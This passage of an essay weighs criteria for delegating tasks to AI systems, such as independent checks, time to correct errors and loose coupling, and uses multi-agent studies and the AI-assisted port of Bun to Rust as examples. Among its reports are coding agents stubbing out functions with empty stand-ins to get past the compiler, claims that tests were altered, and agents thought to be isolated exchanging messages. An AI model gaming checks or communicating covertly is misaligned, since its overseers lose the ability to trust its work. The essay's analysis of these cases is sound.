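*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks closer to ordinary work. It compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated with one another. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The study tested nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in total, and gave the teams and the single agents the same computing budget.

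| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The change averaged −0.3 percent but varied widely by task. In financial analysis, one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. A coordinator then combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

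In the Minecraft tasks, the agents had to craft objects from materials, and each action changed what they could do next. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. One team assigned the recipe to one agent, the list of materials to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the recipe was available immediately and every agent could see the materials. The team used much of its budget on messages.

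Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded in more than about 45 percent of tasks. This result, their best supported, suggests that better models will leave less reason to divide a given task. However, the tests used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people may give newer models harder tasks on which a single agent again does badly. Two of the six sets also used only 20 tasks per combination, so their individual results are imprecise. A company might also get better results than these by spending more on a team than on a single agent.

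Kim and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work caused by failures between agents. The teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about which problems can be divided, and gives little direct evidence about how far one wrong result spreads.

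The best size for a team also depends on the work. Kim and colleagues concluded that, with a fixed budget, each agent had too little left for reasoning once a team grew beyond three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. However, the study measured resource use and not errors.

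*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Misalignment between agents can occur only when a builder has divided the work among them. The other two groups also affect single agents, but a team requires more instructions and produces more results to check.

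### What separation costs

Dividing a problem into parts creates places for errors. If three agents each draft part of a contract, one might use "delivery date" to mean the day the goods leave the factory, while another uses it to mean the day they arrive. Each part reads well on its own, so a reviewer who sees only one wouldn't notice the conflict.

More communication can prevent such errors, but it can also cause others. Kim and colleagues found that separate agents missed necessary context at a rate of 24.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for teams with a coordinator. The separate agents sent no messages, so they could not misunderstand one another. Misunderstandings and similar failures occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in teams with a coordinator and 12.4 percent in teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion, which was higher than the rate for either arrangement alone.

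Some requirements apply to several parts together. In DEC's computers, each power regulator could supply only a limited amount of power, and a set of shared wires called the unibus could not exceed a certain length without an extra component. Each module might be within its own limits while all of them together drew too much power. R1 could deal with this because its rules used the totals. If a builder divides such a problem among separate agents, somebody has to divide the overall limit among them in advance or add up what they have used.

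Solving the parts separately can also give a worse overall answer, even when each part is solved correctly. Suppose two departments ship goods in boxes that hold 10 kilograms each. One has items weighing 6 and 5 kilograms, which need two boxes. The other has items weighing 5 and 4 kilograms, which fit in one. Together the departments use three boxes, although they could have used two by packing the 6 with the 4 and the 5 with the 5.

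How much of this waste is worth accepting depends on how many errors the check catches. In the first section's example, reducing the loss from an uncaught error from 2,000 to 400 was worth 40 per case when the check caught half the errors. If the check catches 90 percent, the same reduction is worth 8 per case. A builder with a weak check should therefore accept a good deal of inefficiency to contain errors, but if the check is strong, it may be better not to divide the problem.

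### When every part works and the whole fails

Nancy Leveson, who had worked with Knight to test the independence of separately written programs, raised a more basic objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argued that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Whether that behavior is safe depends on what the other parts do and on the conditions around them, so an accident can happen even when no part has failed.

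One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded during the descent. The software would have registered this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the ground. The legs and the software each met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how the legs' signal could affect the software.

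A similar accident could happen in a hospital where each clinic has its own AI assistant. The heart clinic's assistant might suggest warfarin, which prevents blood clots, while the joint clinic's assistant suggests ibuprofen for pain. Each drug may be reasonable for the condition that clinic is treating, but together they increase the risk of serious bleeding. Testing each assistant on its own clinic's cases would not reveal the danger, so somebody has to check the patient's complete list of drugs.

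Leveson's objection is strong against approving a system just because all its parts have passed their tests. It is weaker against choosing loosely coupled problems, because parts with fewer connections have fewer ways to combine dangerously. A builder still has to look for connections across the whole system, including unintended ones. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents believed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, so a builder should test separation instead of assuming it.

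A builder can test this by putting a known error into one part and checking whether the others change. If a program prepares twenty customers' bills separately, doubling one customer's electricity use should leave the other nineteen bills unchanged. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a builder testing them should first run the system several times without the error to see how much its answers normally vary. The test should also run long enough for the error to reach monthly totals, shared files and anything else the parts use later.

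## How should a candidate be judged when the criteria conflict?

Most candidates meet some of the four criteria and fail others, and a change that helps with one can hurt another. For example, giving each hospital clinic its own AI assistant keeps some errors within one clinic, but somebody then has to check for dangerous combinations of drugs prescribed by different clinics. A builder has to judge the criteria together, and adding up scores is a poor way to do that.

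### How the criteria depend on one another

The first three criteria matter jointly because a person can stop a wrong answer from doing harm only if they examine it, the check exposes the error, and enough time remains to act. If each of these happens in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, people stop 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the errors. At 80 percent each, they stop only 51 percent, too few for the system in the first section's example to be worth having. If any of the three rates is close to zero, people stop almost no errors, however high the other two are. This happens when nobody can check the answers or when checks finish after the harm is done.

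A candidate's weakness on one criterion can also make it weaker on others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In the model, a worker with limited time and attention may be unable to check carefully or do the work by hand, and so tends to delegate more or check less.

Loose coupling limits the harm from an error even when nobody notices it, so it is outside this chain. But dividing a task into loosely coupled parts creates more to check. Ten parts have ten results to check and 45 pairs that might conflict, and twenty parts have 190 pairs. Somebody has to find out which pairs are unrelated, even though most of them may be.

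### Sums, thresholds and estimates

Suppose a team scores two candidates from 0 to 10 on each of the four criteria (assistant role, easy independent check, time to correct and loose coupling). The first scores 9, 9, 1 and 9, a total of 28. The second scores 6 on each, a total of 24. The first wins, although it leaves almost no time to stop a wrong act. Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but this should not happen when the low score is on one of the first three.

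A minimum threshold avoids this. If every score has to be at least 5, the team rejects the first candidate and keeps the second.

A direct estimate of loss gives a third answer. If we treat the first three scores as rough probabilities, so that 9 means 90 percent, people stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 percent, of the first candidate's errors and 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of the second's. With the other amounts from the first section's value formula, the first candidate is worth having only if the loss from an uncaught error is below about 760, and the second only if it is below about 885. The two are nearly equally bad at stopping errors, which neither the sum nor the threshold shows.

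The choice then depends mostly on how much harm an uncaught error would do. The first candidate's loose coupling may keep that harm small, as when a program recommends an unsuitable film. But loose coupling limits how far an error spreads, not how severe it is where it occurs, so a wrong drug dose may affect only one patient and still kill them.

An estimate is the best of the three methods when a team has measured the error rate, the check and the losses on cases like those it expects. Without such data, the estimate can look precise but depend on guesses, so the team should recalculate it with pessimistic figures. If a plausible change in one figure turns a gain into a large loss, the team doesn't know enough to rely on the estimate.

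Thresholds are more defensible when there is little data or when a single error could be disastrous. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and defend software, has such a rule, in which five properties of an action limit how far an organization may automate it. One is the time available for the decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, nobody has time to review each action before approving it, so the organization must either let the system act without approval or not automate the action. The paper treats reversibility as the most important property because an error that people can undo is only a setback.

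A threshold can reject a use that would do more good than harm. For example, a strict minimum on the time available to correct errors would have excluded driverless cars. A team could allow exceptions where strong evidence shows that the system does better than the people it would replace.

Adding up scores is most useful after the team has removed the dangerous candidates. Among the rest, a larger saving can reasonably make up for a longer development time, for example. Slagle and Wick's method also discarded some candidates before averaging, but its discard rule mainly concerned feasibility.

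### A longer list of properties

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that somebody might delegate to a person or an AI agent: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Contextuality is how much background information the task needs and how sensitive that information is.

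| Criterion | *Intelligent AI Delegation* | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant role | Autonomy, which is separate from the task's characteristics | The level of automation that the rule limits |
| Easy independent check | Verifiability | Verifiability, including independence from the acting model |
| Time to correct | Mainly reversibility | Reversibility and time-criticality |
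| Loose coupling | Modular division of the task | Not a separate property |
| Additional concerns | Privacy, cost and subjectivity, among others | Whether an attacker can influence the system's inputs |

Tomašev and his colleagues have a delegator weigh cost, speed, quality and privacy against one another, but permit delegation only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the delegator divides the task until each piece has a suitable check. The delegator may skip this procedure for short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty, because its overhead could exceed the task's value.

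The rule about verification is sensible, but dividing a task may not produce pieces that anyone can judge separately, as with the bridge support in the previous section. Someone also has to verify the whole, and if no one can, checking the pieces may make people too confident in the result.

The table's last row also shows that the four criteria account only for accidental errors. An attacker can look for inputs that make a system fail, and a check that catches 90 percent of accidental errors may catch almost none of the errors designed to get past it.

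### Five candidates

| Candidate | Can a person decide? | Is there an easy independent check? | Is there time to correct an error? | Does an error stay contained? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring equipment orders | Yes, but only unusual orders need it | Yes, for compatibility and limits | Usually days before shipping | Mostly within one order | Good |
| Translating a code base with a large test suite | Yes, before release | Yes, for the behavior it tests | Plenty before release, little after | No, a fault can reach every user | Good with a gradual release |
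| Summarizing a patient's record | Yes | Partly, since omissions are hard to find | Varies from minutes to days | To one patient, unless others copy it | Poor as a replacement for reading the record |
| Warning of sepsis on a ward | Yes | Yes for a warning, no for a missing one | Hours at most | Mostly, but false alarms distract staff | Only as an addition to normal monitoring |
| Advising on a one-off corporate strategy | Yes | No | Perhaps months, but errors may take years to show | No | Poor for choosing the strategy |

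Configuring orders is the best of the five. An ordinary program can check that the parts are compatible and add up their power needs, and the company can correct most mistakes by sending another part. The main improvement would be to **delay the action** for unusual or expensive orders so an engineer can review them before the factory starts work.

A summary of a patient's record saves time because the doctor reads it instead of the full record. The doctor can quickly check a statement in the summary if it links to the original note, but finding an omission means reading the whole record, which uses up the time saved. The hospital can instead use the system only to answer specific questions, such as when the patient last had a kidney test, with a link to the source. An ordinary program can copy allergies and current drugs directly from their own fields. The system can still miss a relevant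 note, but the doctor is less likely to treat an answer to one question as a complete account of the record.

A sepsis warning system is harder to judge because useful warnings must be both early and accurate. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model mentioned in the assistant section, which scored 0.63. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, and only about one in 38 (183 in total) involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

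A later study of a different model found better results. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* that the share of sepsis patients who died in the hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced the model. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. Results from emergency departments also may not apply to wards. The study supports testing such a system locally, but does not show that any sepsis alarm a hospital buys will reduce deaths.

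The best redesign here is to add a measurement. A warning could prompt a nurse to examine the patient and take blood, and a doctor would then decide on treatment. This catches many false alarms but doesn't help patients the system never flags, so staff have to keep making their usual observations, and the hospital should count the sepsis cases the system misses.

The strategy adviser fails because the board has no way to tell a good recommendation from a persuasive bad one, even though it makes the decision itself and may have months to do so. The result may not show whether the advice was good, because nobody will know how the alternatives would have turned out. A company can split the task, leaving the choice of strategy to the board and having the system check a financial model's arithmetic, find competitors' published prices or list objections to a plan the board has already drafted.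 People can check the arithmetic and the prices, and a bad objection does little harm if the directors can see that it is bad.

### The Bun port

The second candidate in the table has a recent, well-documented example. Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript and TypeScript, two languages used for web applications. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must decide when to free each piece of memory. Mistakes in these decisions had caused crashes and leaks for years. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

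In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he put the cost at about $165,000 at API prices and estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in describing the port as a success. His account is still useful because he details both the checks and the mistakes.

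Sumner began with a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each change, one Claude agent wrote the code, and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which more agents worked through. Finally, he ran Bun's existing test suite, which had more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions of Bun. He merged the port into the main code on May 14, after all the tests passed on six platforms.

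These checks were not equally independent. The compiler is an ordinary program, and people had developed the test suite for the Zig version, so neither was likely to share the writing agents' mistakes. The reviewing agents also ran on Claude. Hiding the writer's reasoning from them may have reduced shared errors, but it could not remove the model's weaknesses. Sumner also read much of the code, but nobody could have read a million new lines carefully in 11 days.

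The agents also found a way around one check. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these, although they did none of the work. He noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions. The later tests would probably have exposed many of the stand-ins anyway, which is an advantage of having several kinds of checks.

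### What the tests could not show

By July 8 the team knew of 19 regressions, features that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. In one case, Claude had put a necessary action inside a Rust check called `debug_assert!`. Rust removes these checks and everything inside them from the finished program, so the feature worked in the version developers test but failed in the one users receive. In another case, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Small test projects would never reach that limit, but some real ones did.

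Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that such gaps were predictable. He pointed out that the test suite had not prevented the many bugs in the Zig code, so it could not show that a million lines of new code were reliable when people had not reviewed them. He is right that passing the tests does not show that the code is free of bugs. But a port only has to match the original's behavior, a narrower goal than that of new software, and the reviewers could compare the two versions file by file. The 19 regressions show that these checks missed some errors, but the share they missed is unknown because nobody knows how many remain.

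Techzine's Dutch news article *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported that critics also complained that the developers had altered some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out changing them. Some changes may have been justified. One test required Bun to give an error when reading data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully. Still, if the people or agents doing a port can edit its tests, somebody else should review each edit.

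The port did not immediately provide all of Rust's protection against memory errors. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which allows operations the compiler cannot verify. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such places. Some are unavoidable because Bun uses C and C++ libraries. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a May report of a more worrying fault, in which a function not marked "unsafe" could leave references to freed memory even when other code used it in ways the compiler accepted.

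A tool called Miri can detect such faults, but only while the code runs. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can report on a particular execution but cannot establish that the code is safe for every way other code might use it. After the merge, the team also began testing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on automatically generated inputs. By July the parsers had been run 100 billion times this way, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. This kind of testing can find cases nobody thought to test, but it mostly reveals crashes and may miss a wrong answer that looks normal.

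### What people have found since

Merging the port did not release it to all of Bun's users, so the team had time to find more mistakes. But Anthropic had already started using the Rust version in Claude Code, its programming tool, on June 17. Willison checked his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. Sumner said startup got faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone had noticed the change. That is some evidence that the port worked, although Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features.

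Meanwhile, open pull requests from Bun's AI account rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27, or by about 67 a day, according to Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). In August, Piirainen, a Bun user, reported more than 5,000 open pull requests in total and several missed release dates in a critical post, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Many of the requests may have been duplicates or unimportant, but the growth still suggests that the agents were proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them. He and colleagues found the same review problem on a smaller scale.

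The first stable release in Rust came on August 20, after more than three months without a stable release. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fixed over 2,900 issues. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another 166 fixes on October 10. Neither figure separates problems caused by the port from other problems, so they cannot be used to calculate the port's error rate.

エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's account from November, describes four things that broke when moving projects from Bun 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. It treats all four as changes in Bun's behavior, not as porting mistakes. Three caused errors or required different code. The fourth was easier to miss: a function that used to return all the waiting data now returned only one piece, so a program could silently lose the rest.

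The October release also included a port of Microsoft's TypeScript checker. The port passed all 51,210 of the official tests that Sumner lists, but he wrote that "conformance tests aren't enough" for such a complex program. His team deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and compared the new checker's output with the original's, requiring every error to match in file, line, column and code. Anyone porting a program can use the original in this way to check cases the test suite leaves out. A port that matches the original will also reproduce its mistakes, so the comparison cannot replace tests of what the program should do.

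Porting Bun was a good use of AI by the second criterion, and also by the third until people began using the new version. It was weaker on the fourth because one mistake in Bun can affect every application that runs on it. A builder could improve a similar project by releasing the port to a small share of users first, keeping the old version ready, and widening the release only after a set period without serious faults.

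### Would better systems make the criteria unnecessary?

The case for dropping the criteria is that checking costs money and takes time, while the errors it prevents are becoming rarer. With the first section's amounts, a check that catches 90 percent of errors saves about 89 per case when the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, but only about 9 when it is wrong 0.5 percent of the time. The check itself costs 5, so it then loses money if waiting for the reviewer costs more than about 4 per case. A company that keeps every old check as its systems improve will eventually lose money on most of them, and in medicine the delay could also harm patients.

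Critics reply that people use better systems for more important work. If an uncaught error costs 20,000 instead of 2,000, the check again saves about 90 per case even at the lower error rate. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organizations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. Bun may be an example. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most of its pull requests came from people prompting Claude, but that most now came from Claude prompting Claude. When errors are rarer, approvers can also become less careful, and an audit has to cover more cases to find any errors.

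Measurements of AI agents give some support to the critics. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 59 minutes, but reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The odds of success were therefore about four times as high on tasks a quarter as long. If the same relationship held at higher reliability, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 36 seconds.

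Newer models can handle much longer tasks. METR's standard estimate was that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on tasks of 11.3 hours. If success fell with task length in the same way for that model, it would succeed 80 percent of the time at nearly three hours and 99 percent of the time at about seven minutes. The seven-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR's tests cannot measure such high reliability well and the relationship between length and success differs between models. But a builder who needs 99 percent reliability should not choose tasks by the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

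OpenAI's own figures suggest that people still contribute a good deal to long tasks. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A count of completed tasks would therefore overstate what the agents could do alone. Some interventions may have clarified what the researcher wanted instead of correcting a mistake, and the share of tasks needing intervention may fall quickly.

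Neither side's argument applies equally to all four criteria. Approval of each answer is the easiest to drop, because it slows every case and its benefit shrinks as the error rate falls. Containment is harder to give up. If thousands of organizations use the same model, one rare fault can affect all of them at once, and a low average error rate is a poor guide to the size of that loss.

A builder who wants to remove the approver can calculate how much evidence to ask for. In the earlier example, the break-even error rate was about 0.28 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below that, the builder needs about 1,070 representative cases in a row without an error. If an uncaught error costs ten times as much, the break-even rate falls to about 0.028 percent, and the number of cases needed rises to about 10,800. Cases from the system's earlier, easier work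 do not count towards either total.
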